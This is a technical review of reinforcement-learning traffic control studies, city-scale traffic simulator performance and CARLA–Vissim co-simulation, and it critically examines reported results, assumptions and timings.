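A policy that rewards cars for clearing their own queue can leave cars on a quiet side street waiting indefinitely. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, tried to prevent this on an 18-intersection network in Colorado Springs, where autonomous cars replaced the signals. They kept the stop-or-go choice but added two penalties. One grows as the queues at an intersection become more unequal. The other applies when a car chooses go while cars on conflicting paths are about to enter. It depends on a threat score, which is the number of those conflicting cars divided by five, capped at 1.

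The average wait was 7.09 seconds with human drivers and signals, 5.69 seconds with 40% autonomous cars, and 3.71 seconds with 90%. The 99th-percentile wait fell from 135 seconds to 61 with 90% autonomous cars. Fuel use was about 5% lower than with signals and hardly varied with the share of autonomous cars.

The signals were again a weak baseline. Throughout the 500 seconds measured, at least one approach had an average wait of more than a minute, which Islam and Li describe as complete gridlock under fixed timings. A traffic engineer would first try retiming the signals, and the study doesn't show how much of the improvement that would achieve. The signal case also had no autonomous cars, so the comparison combines the effect of removing signals with the effect of changing how cars drive.

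Islam and Li report a "conflict rate", the share of the policy's go decisions that a built-in rule overrides because they risk a collision. It is easily mistaken for a collision rate. At 90% penetration, the conflict rate was 2.85%, compared with 20.58% for an earlier policy by Wang and colleagues. At 50% penetration, the rule still overrode about one in five of the new policy's go decisions, so the policy's safety in mixed traffic depends heavily on that rule.

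Autonomous cars can only regulate an intersection if enough of them arrive there, so Islam and Li also tried steering them towards roads where they were scarce. A central program predicts the share of autonomous cars on each road and sends out a map that shortens the roads with a shortage. If the target share is 85% and the predicted share is 60%, a 200 m road is listed as 150 m. Each car checks for a new route only some of the time, and doesn't take one that is more than 20% longer than its shortest path.

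At 90% penetration, this routing reduced the average wait further, from 3.71 to 3.34 seconds. At 40%, it raised the wait slightly, from 5.69 to 5.85 seconds, probably because sending scarce autonomous cars to one intersection took them away from another. Islam and Li also report that at 40% the routing increased the average number of vehicles crossing each intersection in 500 seconds from 1,483 to 1,621. Those counts can't be right as they stand, because with 18 intersections and at most 745 finished trips, they imply more than 35 crossings per trip.

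### Building three cities out of separate intersections

The Colorado Springs results all come from one small part of the city. Jayawardana and colleagues, by contrast, simulated every signalised intersection they could identify in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Their abstract gives the number as 6,011, but the main text gives 6,110, which matches the sum of the city totals (621, 4,276 and 1,213).

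Jayawardana and colleagues kept the traffic signals and studied what eco-driving would achieve across ordinary intersections, including those where it works badly. Earlier studies had put its benefit anywhere from 2% to 56%, mostly based on one or a few intersections.

They built each intersection from public data:

- **Layout.** OpenStreetMap supplied the lanes, their lengths and the speed limits, and the US Geological Survey supplied the slopes. Standard methods filled in missing values.
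- **Traffic.** Daily counts on each road became hourly flows, with 8.4% of the day's traffic in a peak hour and 5.5% in an off-peak hour. A road with 10,000 cars a day therefore gets 840 or 550 an hour. Many Californian streets had no counts, so the researchers estimated flows that fitted the known ones and balanced at every junction.
- **Turns.** Turning data were not available, so 5% of the cars on an approach turn for each turning lane. Every turn has its own protected signal phase.
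- **Signals.** A search through fixed timings found the best plan for each intersection.
- **Drivers.** Drone recordings of a signalised intersection in Florida supplied the range of human driving styles.
- **Emissions.** The standard US emissions model takes about three minutes per scenario, which would add up to almost six years for a million scenarios. The researchers trained 88 small neural networks to imitate it.

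The study covers about a million scenarios but only about 49,000 different traffic situations, which are combinations of intersection, four levels of adoption and two times of day. That is still far more variety than in Colorado Springs. The other factors affect only emissions, with seasons and weather changing the temperature and humidity used in the calculation, and electric and hybrid engines changing what the vehicles emit.

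A single policy for all these intersections would have been very hard to train, so Jayawardana and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 28 groups by adoption level, number of lanes and number of signal phases. They trained two policies for each group, one with a heavier penalty for stopping. Each policy sets a car's acceleration based on the car's speed, the vehicles around it and the timing of the signal ahead. SUMO's ordinary rules handle lane changes.

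### Three checks in place of a network

Each intersection runs separately, with simplified neighbours upstream that release cars in bunches as real signals do. These "ghost intersections" are synthetic, so they don't copy the actual neighbours, and nobody eco-drives at them. Jayawardana and colleagues recognise that a change at one intersection could cause trouble at the next. They therefore accept a policy only if it passes three checks:

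- **Throughput.** At least as many cars must get through the intersection as with human driving.
- **Room downstream.** The next intersection must be able to absorb any extra cars. To test this, the researchers increased the traffic into all the intersections and looked for the largest increase at which average queues filled no more than 30% of the lane at 99% of them. On a 150 m lane, 30% is a queue of six cars.
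- **Waiting upstream.** Cars at the preceding intersection must not wait longer than before. This includes cars that can't yet enter the simulation because the road is full.

For each scenario, the researchers chose the policy with the lowest emissions among those that passed. If none passed or none reduced emissions, they used ordinary human driving and recorded no benefit.

The checks address a weakness of single-intersection experiments, and the upstream one would detect a car that glides slowly enough to hold up the traffic behind it. But they use averages, and a lane that is 30% full on average can still fill up for part of every signal cycle. The downstream test also allows 1% of intersections to fail, which is about 60 in these three cities. In a connected network, a queue from one of those could block several others.

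The checks miss some interactions. If every car eco-drives, cars leave each intersection at different times, which changes when they arrive at the next signal. The simulations never include this effect, because the neighbouring intersections always have human drivers. The savings at successive intersections also may not add up, because a car that adjusts its speed for one signal may reach the next at a worse time. Routes are fixed, so drivers can't switch to streets where traffic has become smoother.

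Jayawardana and colleagues review earlier work that suggests how much this could matter. In one study, telling a single car about signal timings saved up to 22% at one intersection, but only 8% in a road network with many cars. In another, with two intersections and heavy traffic, an eco-driving car accelerated so slowly that it held up the cars behind it and raised emissions. These studies used different methods, so the drop from 22% to 8% can't be used as a correction factor for the three cities.

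### Emission cuts and where they occur

Jayawardana and colleagues report that carbon dioxide emissions at intersections fall by 11–22%, depending on the city, when every car eco-drives. In the detailed results for peak and off-peak hours, the largest reduction is just over 21%. The table shows the reduction at peak hours for each level of adoption.

| City | 10% of cars | 20% of cars | 50% of cars | All cars |
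|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5.6% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Los Angeles | 4.6% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| San Francisco | 6.4% | 7.2% | 9.6% | 10.9% |

The first adopters contribute the most, because human drivers behind an eco-driving car have to drive more smoothly too. Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that 10% adoption gives 25–50% of the full benefit, though the table's figures for San Francisco imply almost 60%.

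Savings were larger at intersections with long approaches and high speed limits, which probably explains why Atlanta gained most. A car on a short block has little distance to adjust its speed. A test on 14 intersections, rather than thousands, could easily have missed this pattern.

About 70% of the benefit came from 20% of the intersections. Eco-driving may require equipment that broadcasts the signal timings, and a city could install it at those intersections first. But the best 20% at one level of adoption overlapped little with those at another, so equipment installed for the first adopters might be in the wrong places as adoption grows. The ranking also comes from simulating each intersection separately, and it is unknown whether the same intersections would remain the best in a connected network.

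Jayawardana and colleagues compare the national savings to the emissions of Israel at the low end and Nigeria at the high end. The national estimate is much less reliable than the city results because it assumes that the three cities represent the whole country. It also counts every mile on an arterial or collector road, even a rural one, as driving at a signalised intersection.

They call their estimate a lower bound, because better policies might succeed where theirs failed and because real signals are seldom timed as well as the simulated ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but other assumptions push the estimate upwards. In the simulation, every pedestrian obeys the rules, every turn has a protected phase, and cars receive exact signal timings from up to 750 m away. Choosing the best policy separately for each scenario can also exaggerate the benefit if the same simulation runs are used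 both to choose the policy and to measure its performance. The estimate is a lower bound only if these effects, together with the missing interactions between intersections, inflate it by less than the omitted gains would add.

### Standard algorithms on IntersectionZoo

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark from largely the same team, extends the approach to ten US cities. It contains 16,334 signalised intersections, from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. As in the three-city study, each intersection is simulated separately, with simple neighbouring intersections. If a policy reduces the number of cars that get through an intersection, its emission benefit there counts as zero.

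Jayawardana and colleagues used the benchmark to test four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, each controlling a third of the cars. They trained and tested each one on Salt Lake City, then did the same on Atlanta. All four did badly, including the best, DDPG. At many approaches, the learned driving produced higher emissions than human driving or let fewer cars through.

The two better algorithms were then tested in two harder settings. In the first, the test intersections combined features such as lane length, speed limit and traffic volume in ways absent from training, although each value lay within the training range. Human driving was better than the learned policies in almost every case. In the second, policies trained in Salt Lake City were tested in Atlanta, where they also performed poorly.

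One of the four algorithms, PPO, also produced the 11–22% cuts in the three-city study. The success there must therefore owe a great deal to the separate policies for similar intersections, the choice of the best one for each scenario, and the return to human driving where none worked. Returning to human driving has a large effect on the average. Suppose a policy cuts emissions by 20% at half of a city's intersections and raises them by 20% at the other half, with equal traffic at each. Its average effect is zero, but if cars use the policy only where it helps, the average becomes a 10% cut.

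A real system could also switch eco-driving off at intersections where it does harm, but the operator would have to know which ones those are. In the study, that information comes from a simulation that uses estimated traffic volumes and a uniform 5% turning rate, so some intersections would probably get the wrong setting.

### Testing separately trained policies together

Jayawardana and colleagues justify treating intersections separately by arguing that optimising eco-driving across a whole network is intractable. That is a good reason to train policies on separate intersections but a much weaker reason to test them that way, because a trained policy needs no further optimisation. Researchers could run the existing policies in a simulation of a connected district, with every suitable car using them at every signal, and measure the results. Patel did something similar for reservations in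 Austin, using separate simulations to choose the intersections and a network simulation to check the choice.

Traffic demand is one practical obstacle to simulating connected networks. Separate intersections need only a traffic count for each approach, which Jayawardana and colleagues note spared them from calibrating origins and destinations. A connected district needs simulated trips, so that the cars leaving one intersection arrive at the next in plausible numbers. In the Colorado Springs experiments, changing those trips was enough to turn a gain over signals into a loss.

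A combined experiment would directly measure the error from treating intersections separately, which neither kind of study does. For example, if the separate simulations predicted a 15% cut in emissions for a district and the connected simulation predicted 9%, the error would be six percentage points. Repeating the comparison in districts with long and short blocks, in light and heavy traffic, would show where the separate predictions are accurate. If the error followed a stable pattern, researchers could use that pattern to correct the estimates for thousands of other intersections, but adding up separate intersections would not reliably estimate the effect on a city if the error varied as erratically as the waits in Colorado Springs.

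## How many vehicles simulators can handle, and how fast

Testing trained policies together in a connected city means simulating every car in it. The amount of computing depends mainly on the total number of vehicle updates. With 100,000 cars on the road, each updated ten times a second, an hour of traffic takes 100,000 × 10 × 3,600 = 3.6 billion updates. Training a controller on a thousand such runs, or episodes, takes 3.6 trillion.

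| Speed of the program | One hour of traffic | A thousand episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 updates a second | 6 hours 40 minutes | 278 days |
| 10 million updates a second | 6 minutes | 100 hours |

Updating each car once a second instead of ten times cuts all these figures by a factor of ten, and some of the most impressive published speeds depend on this. But a car at 10 m/s then moves 10 m per step. In the earlier reservation example, a car held a 4 m tile for 0.4 seconds, so the simulator could miss a collision there.

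Published vehicle numbers are often totals for all the trips in a run, not the number of cars on the road at one time. MANTA, the Bay Area simulator, simulated 3.27 million trips between 5 a.m. and noon. If the average trip lasted 15 minutes, about 117,000 cars were on the road at a time. Yedavalli and colleagues report that the simulation took just over four minutes with half-second steps. Assuming the same average trip length, that is about 24 million vehicle updates a second.

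### Neighbouring cars

Each car's next move depends on the car in front, so the program can't calculate each car's movement in isolation. Suppose car B follows car A, both at 10 m/s, and two processors each update one of the cars in one-second steps. If A is moved before B's processor measures the gap between them, the gap comes out 10 m too long. In another run, B's processor might measure the gap first, so the results would differ by chance.

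Zhang, Ao and colleagues (2024), in *A GPU-accelerated Large-scale Simulator for Transportation System Optimization Benchmarking*, describe MOSS, a simulator that updates cars in two phases. First it copies every car's position and speed into a read-only snapshot. Then each car's update reads its neighbours' data from the snapshot and changes only that car's record, so no update has to wait for another. MOSS also keeps the cars in each lane in order and stores links from each car to the ones ahead and behind, in its own lane and the adjacent ones, so finding a neighbour takes one step however many cars are in the city.

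MANTA and its successor LPSim represent each metre of lane as one byte of memory, which holds either the speed of the car there or a code for "empty". They find the next car ahead by reading the bytes in front of each car. When two cars try to enter the same metre of road, LPSim lets only one of them write to that byte. *Large Scale Multi-GPU Based Parallel Traffic Simulation for Accelerated Traffic Assignment* (Jiang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced this safeguard to avoid losing vehicles. It doesn't represent right of way, since the car whose calculation reaches the byte first gets in.

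### Threads and graphics processors

Multithreading divides the cars among the cores of an ordinary processor, which typically has a few dozen. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. This suits traffic simulation well, because the same car-following rule is applied to each car's data.

A GPU works less well when cars are doing different things. Its cores run in groups, and if half the cars in a group are changing lanes, the cores handling the other half sit idle while the lane-changing instructions run. Jiang and colleagues found that this idling reduced LPSim's performance by a factor of ten. Sorting the trips by departure time, so that each group handled cars in similar situations, cut the loss to a factor of two. But the run time fell only from 195 to 171 seconds, because the program spent much of its time fetching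 data from memory.

### Dividing the map

A single GPU may not have enough memory for a whole region, so LPSim can divide the map among several. Roads that cross the boundary between two GPUs' areas belong to a "ghost zone", which both GPUs store. When a car is about to enter the zone, the first GPU copies the car's data to the second, and both calculate its movement. Once the car leaves the zone, the first GPU deletes its copy.

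*What Every Computer Scientist Needs To Know About Parallelization*, a 2025 guide that uses road traffic as a case study, recommends dividing the network geographically but warns that this makes it difficult to synchronise the simulation and divide the network efficiently. When Jiang and colleagues assigned intersections to GPUs at random, the simulation aborted. The table shows run times in seconds for a more careful division that put about the same number of intersections on each GPU.

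| Trips | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 382 | 353 | 440 | 690 |
| 12 million | 1,535 | 1,183 | 1,088 | 1,306 |
| 20 million | 2,554 | 1,747 | 1,459 | 1,639 |
| 24 million | Could not run | Could not run | 1,745 | 1,939 |

With 3 million trips, eight GPUs took almost twice as long as one. Even with 20 million, four GPUs were only 1.75 times as fast as one. The main benefit of adding GPUs is therefore extra memory, which few cities need. In the data Jiang and colleagues used, the Bay Area's nine counties generate 17.8 million car trips on a typical weekday, so the largest test exceeds a full day's real demand there.

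Jiang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to communication between GPUs, but they estimate that communication makes up about 0.1% of the computing load. The time GPUs spend waiting for the slowest one to finish each step might explain this discrepancy.

### Routes

Calculating routes can take much longer than simulating the traffic. In MANTA, finding the shortest path for every trip took 62 minutes on an ordinary processor, about 15 times as long as the simulation itself. But routes are easy to calculate in parallel, because each driver's shortest path doesn't depend on anyone else's when traffic is ignored.

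If drivers never change route, the program has to calculate routes only once. Dynamic traffic assignment recalculates them as travel times change. Fifty rounds, the number used for downtown Austin, would take MANTA about 55 hours if each round recalculated every route, far longer than the headline figure of four minutes.

### Calls to an outside controller

A researcher's controller usually runs as a separate program, often written in Python. SUMO exchanges data with it through a socket, a channel for passing messages between programs. Zhang and colleagues found that this exchange slowed SUMO further, and built CityFlow so that Python could call it directly.

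The delay matters most when the controller drives individual cars. If each exchange takes a tenth of a millisecond, reading data from 10,000 cars and sending each a command, one car at a time, takes two seconds per step. At ten steps per simulated second, that adds up to 20 hours for each simulated hour. Sending all the commands in one batch avoids most of this delay, and MOSS has batch functions that do this. The controller's own calculations also take time, which most speed tests of city simulators leave out.

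### CityFlow and City Brain Lab

CityFlow was an early attempt to make city-scale reinforcement learning practical. In 2019, using eight threads, it ran 72 steps a second on a 30-by-30 grid with tens of thousands of vehicles, compared with about three for SUMO. CityFlow was faster than SUMO even with one thread, so part of the gain came from better data structures. For example, it calculates in advance every point where two paths cross inside an intersection, then records approaching cars at those points so that it doesn't have to search for all the vehicles nearby.

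*CBLab* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presented City Brain Lab, a toolkit with a faster simulator. Earlier programs gathered the information for all cars and then calculated all their movements. City Brain Lab does both for one car before going on to the next, so the processor doesn't have to fetch the same data from memory twice. On a 40-core machine, simulating an hour of traffic in Shanghai, with 8,474 intersections and about 120,000 vehicles, took SUMO 6,174 seconds, CityFlow 664 and City Brain Lab 472.

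Liang and colleagues say the improvement over CityFlow is usually 30–40%. Their table for six cities shows run time falling by 16–36%, with the largest reduction in the smallest city. The comparison with SUMO is less surprising given that SUMO does nearly all its work on one core of what was a 40-core machine.

In a separate test with 100,000 vehicles on the road at once, City Brain Lab took 0.26 seconds per step, or about 380,000 vehicle updates a second, and SUMO took 8.9 seconds, or about 11,000. At those rates, the simulated hour that requires 3.6 billion updates would take City Brain Lab 2.6 hours and SUMO almost four days.

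City Brain Lab also simplifies intersections. It holds each car for a short time and then places it on the next road, without tracking its movement through the intersection. Liang and colleagues did this because cars in large SUMO and CityFlow simulations often blocked one another inside intersections, causing deadlock. Some of those deadlocks were surely artificial, but real intersections also deadlock, and a simulator that can't reproduce this will underestimate the harm from a controller that sends too many cars into a full district.

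### City simulators on graphics processors

*MOSS* (Zhang, Ao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its GPU simulator took 37.7 seconds to simulate an hour of traffic on a network with 2.46 million vehicles. CityFlow took 3,807 seconds, and MATSim, a mesoscopic simulator, took 395. The benchmarking paper reports 42.8 seconds for MOSS on the same network, or 84 steps a second.

A detailed simulation that runs ten times as fast as a coarse one weakens the usual reason for using coarse models, which is speed. However, the detailed simulation ran on a GPU and the coarse one on an ordinary processor, so the comparison doesn't show that the coarse method itself is slower. The timings also exclude writing results to disk, which Zhang, Ao and colleagues recognise as a bottleneck. With ten steps per simulated second instead of one, the same simulated hour would take about seven minutes to run.

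The benchmarking paper also estimates how many vehicles each program can handle at ten steps a second: under 10,000 for SUMO, about 130,000 for CityFlow, about 150,000 for City Brain Lab and more than 10 million for MOSS. These figures count vehicles, not vehicle updates per second, which would be ten times higher. The MOSS figure is about four times the largest number of vehicles in the published tests.

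MOSS achieves this scale partly by leaving out conflicts inside intersections. Cars obey the signals but don't yield to others whose paths cross theirs. Zhang, Ao and colleagues left out these conflicts for the same reason as Liang and colleagues, and acknowledge the omission as a limitation. This matters little if the signals never release conflicting streams together. But left turns through gaps in oncoming traffic are unrealistic, and reservation control has no conflicts to manage because cars can already pass through one another. AORTA made the opposite compromise by replacing tiles with a stricter rule that kept conflicting turns apart.

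LPSim covers a larger road network, with 224,223 intersections and dead ends. With two V100 GPUs, it simulated 9.01 million trips from midnight to noon in 21 minutes. Jiang and colleagues report a time of 2.4 minutes on two newer A100s, 113 times as fast as an ordinary processor. But another table in their paper lists about 22 minutes for two A100s and doesn't include the number of trips. If both times are for the same simulation and the longer one is correct, the A100s were about 12 times as fast as the ordinary processor.

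How LPSim models driving is a bigger concern for research on cooperative control. According to the published pseudocode, a car applies the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) only if its leader is within twice the distance the car covers in one step, which is 10 m at 10 m/s with half-second steps. Otherwise its speed jumps straight to the free-flow speed. The car in the earlier IDM example, 20 m behind its leader, would therefore ignore the leader. The actual program may be more refined, but a simulator that worked this way could not be used to measure the benefit of eco-driving, which consists almost entirely of gentler acceleration and braking.

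| Simulator | Network and vehicles | Hardware | Time step | Time taken | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityFlow | 900 intersections, tens of thousands of vehicles | 8 processor threads | Not stated | 72 steps a second | Few lane changes, according to Liang and colleagues |
| City Brain Lab | 8,474 intersections, about 120,000 vehicles | 40-core processor | 1 s | 1 hour of traffic in 472 s | Cars skip the inside of intersections |
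| MOSS | 26,479 intersections, 2.46 million vehicles | One RTX 4090 GPU | 1 s | 1 hour of traffic in 38–43 s | No conflicts inside intersections |
| LPSim | 224,223 intersections and dead ends, 9.01 million trips | Two V100 GPUs | Not stated; 0.5 s in MANTA | 12 hours of traffic in 21 min | Positions to the nearest metre, simple intersections |

So far, researchers have used this speed mainly for traffic signal control. Zhang, Ao and colleagues trained a controller for 7,428 intersections in Shanghai, and it cut average travel time by 1.7% compared with max-pressure control. In Nanchang, with 1,274 intersections, the reduction was 6.5%. *CityLight* (2024) also used MOSS to train signal controllers, on networks of up to 76,806 roads.

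In the benchmarking paper, five of the seven learned signal controllers produced longer travel times than fixed timings in Beijing, while max-pressure beat fixed timings in all four cities tested. Each learned controller had only four hours of training, so some might have improved with more. Still, the methods came from research that mostly used small road networks, and success there did not guarantee that they would work in a city.

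### Newer work with SUMO and flow models

Several newer projects run many copies of SUMO at once. *BigSUMO* (2026) describes a system that can run hundreds of simulations in parallel, each with different traffic or signal settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) spreads copies over several machines to collect training data faster. Running copies in parallel is an efficient way to complete a thousand episodes, but it doesn't make any single run faster, so if one copy takes four days to simulate an hour of city traffic, a hundred parallel copies still take four days.

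Large single runs remain slow. In *BO4Mob* (2025), run times ranged from under a second for one freeway ramp to over 11 hours for a full region. These runs used SUMO's faster mesoscopic mode on a 96-core server, though a single run can't use most of those cores.

Another option is to simplify SUMO's intersections. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization* (2025) simulated 24 hours of traffic in Brussels in at most 11 minutes by letting cars jump across intersections. The cars still stop at red lights and give way from minor roads, but they can't block the intersection or wait inside it to turn left. SUMO models an intersection in detail only when the road beyond is more than 40% occupied. *Simulation-Free Estimation of Traffic Flows from Sparse Count Data* (2026) uses the same set-up. The set-up is a sensible compromise for estimating flows because it keeps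 the detail where spillback is likely, but it removes most of what a cooperative controller would act on.

*LightSim* (2026) divides roads into cells and calculates how much traffic passes from each cell to the next. This lets it run 800 to 21,000 times faster than real time on networks of 1 to 64 intersections, so an hour of traffic takes at most 4.5 seconds to simulate. It is useful for comparing signal timings, but it can't test a driving controller because it doesn't simulate individual cars.

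Some studies still use small road networks, even though faster simulators are available. For example, the November 2026 roundabout study by Dailisan and colleagues ran SUMO on 16 intersections.

### Simulators built on recorded scenes

Another group of simulators lets a trained driving model control steering and acceleration directly. They simulate many short scenes at once, mostly taken from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They run far faster than CARLA because they don't render camera images.

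Waymax takes 2.86 milliseconds to advance 16 scenes by one step on one V100 GPU, according to Fu and colleagues. With the maximum of 128 road users in every scene, that is about 716,000 road-user updates a second. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reports a peak of 2.3 million for its simulator, but this count includes parked cars and other road users that hardly move. The peak is about 200,000 when counting only road users that have somewhere to go. An average scene has 10.8 of these.

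In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), PufferDrive, a newer simulator, ran more than a million steps a second on its own. With the neural network that drives the cars and the learning process included, the rate fell to about 46,000 on a T4 GPU. The network and the learning process therefore took at least 95% of the time, so a faster simulator could have sped up training by only about 5%. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a training speed of 300,000 steps a second on a single GPU.

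How much driving can be simulated in a given time depends on the neural network's design as well as the hardware. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two networks of similar size on the same type of GPU for eight to ten days. One accumulated 630 years of simulated driving and the other 57.

Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. For the faster network, they ran 16,384 scenes in parallel with 32 cars in each, or about 524,000 cars at once. Each scene covers a square 200 m across and lasts 20 to 40 seconds, and no car passes between scenes, so the run doesn't simulate Tartu's traffic as a whole. In half the scenes every traffic light is off, and in the rest the lights change at random, at least once every ten seconds.

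These conditions suit the purpose of teaching a car to handle many local situations, but they can't show what happens to traffic over a network. In the earlier spillback example, a 150 m road took four minutes to fill, and a 40-second scene ends long before that. Many traffic signals take more than 40 seconds to complete one cycle. Drivers also can't respond to congestion by choosing another route across town.

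Running more recorded scenes doesn't test longer journeys. A scene with 10.8 moving road users and eight simulated seconds takes about 860 updates. The 3.6 billion updates needed for one hour of city traffic would be enough for about 4 million such scenes, but no journey in them would last longer than eight seconds.

Some learned driver models have similar limits. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) used a commercial model with a cap on the number of vehicles at each location, which was high enough for the intersections in that study. The model was also optimised for scenarios of up to 20 seconds, whereas a city-wide simulation would need such a model to behave sensibly for a whole trip.

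### Driving individual cars in a whole city

The fast city simulators therefore handle more traffic but generally offer less control over individual cars than the recorded-scene simulators. CityFlow lets users control signals and add vehicles. City Brain Lab's benchmarks cover signals and congestion pricing, although a programmer can replace its driving model. MOSS also lets users set routes, speed limits and lane directions, but its listed controls don't include a car's acceleration. LPSim's speed tests involve no outside controller. Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive let a controller drive every car, but only in small, short scenes. SUMO lets a controller drive individual cars in a connected network, but it runs much more slowly.

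Combining the two would take a manageable amount of computing time for a test. If a learned policy drives 10,000 of the 100,000 cars and decides ten times a second, an hour of traffic requires 360 million decisions. At PufferDrive's training speeds, that would take between 20 minutes (at 300,000 steps a second) and just over two hours (at 46,000). A finished policy would run faster because it is no longer being trained. Training in the whole city would take much longer, at 14 to 91 days for a thousand one-hour episodes.

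Even SUMO is fast enough for an occasional connected test of finished policies. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured, simulating an hour of traffic with 100,000 cars in one-second steps takes about nine hours, plus the time for the controller. Intersections are a harder problem than computing power. MOSS and City Brain Lab simplified them to prevent deadlocks, so testing cooperative control would require restoring the conflicts and then determining which of the resulting deadlocks would also occur on real streets.

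## Joining vehicle simulators to traffic simulators

Traffic simulators can cover a city but don't simulate what a car's sensors would detect. CARLA simulates the sensors but can't cover a city, and its traffic signals are much simpler than the controllers that engineers set up in Vissim. Co-simulation runs both kinds of program together and exchanges vehicle and signal states between them at each time step. CARLA has supported co-simulation with SUMO since version 0.9.8, according to *OpenCAMS* (Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues, 2025).

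### One synchronised step

Each vehicle has an owner, the simulator that calculates how it moves. The other simulator holds a copy, which goes wherever the owner's data puts it. Ashayer, Haris and Sartipi (2026), in *A Corridor-Scale CARLA–VISSIM Co-Simulation Framework for Multi-Intersection Urban Traffic*, assign each vehicle to the simulator that created it. Vissim owns the background traffic, the pedestrians and the signals, and CARLA owns the car under test. A step covers 0.05 seconds and goes roughly like this:

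1. Each simulator moves the vehicles it owns. Vissim also moves the pedestrians and advances the signals.
2. Each compares its current list of vehicles with the list from the previous step and reports any that have appeared or left. The other simulator creates or deletes the copies.
3. Each sends the position, direction and velocity of everything it owns. A conversion flips the sideways axis, because the two programs use different coordinates.
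4. Each moves its copies to the new positions. CARLA applies all the changes in one batch.
5. CARLA sets its traffic lights to match Vissim's. At start-up, the software has already linked each CARLA light to a controller and signal group in Vissim.
6. Both simulators go on to the next step.

Copying in both directions lets the two groups of vehicles react to each other. The test car's cameras pick up the Vissim cars, and a Vissim car approaching the test car from behind brakes for it. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes a simpler approach, in which either SUMO or CARLA leads for the whole scenario and the other follows.

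In the Chattanooga system, each car is owned by the same simulator throughout. When a car leaves the network, that simulator deletes it, and the copy in the other simulator disappears too. Ownership would have to change if researchers wanted to simulate every car passing through one area, such as a single intersection, in full detail.

At such a handover, SUMO can supply the car's speed and lane but not its steering angle or the load on its suspension. Driving software that starts at the border also has no record of the road users it would already have detected. One remedy is to feed the software data from the copy's sensors for a few seconds before it takes control. A car handed back to SUMO halfway through a lane change has to jump into one lane or the other, because cars in SUMO can't move sideways within a lane unless the modeller turns on its finer lane model.

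### A lag of a tenth of a second

Suppose the traffic simulator controls car A, and CARLA controls car B, which follows 20 m behind. Both cars travel at 15 m/s, and each simulator receives the other's data 0.1 seconds late. Each simulator's copy of the other's car is therefore 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 m behind the car's actual position. In CARLA, the copy of A is too close to B, so the gap measures 18.5 m. In the traffic simulator, the copy of B is too far back, so the gap measures 21.5 m, which is 3 m more than in CARLA.

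This affects traffic flow as well as safety. If B's software keeps a gap of 2 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel, its target gap is 24.5 m. It keeps that distance from the copy of A, so B is really 26 m behind A. With cars 5 m long, a lane in which every driver made this error would carry about 1,740 vehicles an hour instead of 1,830. That 5% loss is at least as large as some of the gains reported for cooperative control.

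At a crossing, the lag can create a false collision or hide a real one. If B crosses A's path 1 m behind A's rear bumper, B hits A's delayed copy in CARLA, although the vehicles' real positions never overlap.

A constant, known lag is easy to correct by moving each copy forward by its speed times the lag. Even if A is braking hard at 6 m/s², a 0.1 s lag then leaves an error of only ½ × 6 × 0.1² = 0.03 m. If the lag varies, every message needs a time stamp so that the receiving program can calculate how far to move the copy.

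Slow processing can also make the lag grow if updates pile up and the program works through them in order. Ashayer and colleagues prevent this by keeping only the latest state of each vehicle, but that state may still be out of date. In their system, one missed update would put a car's copy 0.75 m out of place at 15 m/s.

### The Chattanooga corridor

Ashayer and colleagues simulated a network along Martin Luther King Jr. Boulevard in Chattanooga, Tennessee. It has 15 connected intersections, five with signals and ten with stop signs on the connecting streets. At peak load, about 100 vehicles and 100 pedestrians were active at once.

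CARLA and Vissim needed the same map. Ashayer and colleagues took street layouts and building outlines from OpenStreetMap and ground heights from a 2011 aerial lidar survey. They combined the streets and terrain in RoadRunner, a map-building program, and corrected misaligned lanes, unrealistic turning paths and breaks in the road by hand. They then exported the roads to both simulators and adjusted the pavement heights in Vissim because the automatically generated pavements didn't quite fit the sloping ground.

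Ashayer and colleagues ran Vissim, which works only on Windows, in a virtual machine on the Linux computer that ran CARLA. A message's round trip between the two took a negligible 0.073 milliseconds, but processing the exchanged data took just under 25 milliseconds per step on average. The simulation had to run in real time because a person was driving with a steering wheel and pedals. The exchange used about half of each 50-millisecond step on average, leaving the rest for moving the traffic and drawing the scene. They mention variation while vehicles were being created but don't give the time for the slowest step.

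They checked the result mainly by watching it. CARLA's lights matched Vissim's, pedestrians crossed when they had a green light, and Vissim's cars reacted to the human-driven car. Once the system was running steadily, they saw no duplicates, no ghost vehicles and no noticeable loss of synchronisation. But a copy that is 0.75 m out of place is hard to spot in a busy street, and they did not publish the distances between vehicles and their copies.

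Faults appeared at start-up and after long runs, and Ashayer and colleagues cleared them by restarting. They don't say how long a run had to be before faults appeared. Restarting is a nuisance in a five-minute run but a serious obstacle when simulating a two-hour rush hour, because it empties the queues that the experiment is meant to measure.

The study doesn't report delay, travel time or throughput. Ashayer and colleagues chose vehicle flows they considered typical of a city but didn't compare the simulated traffic with counts from the real street. A human drove the only car that CARLA controlled, so the study tested neither self-driving software nor cooperation between vehicles.

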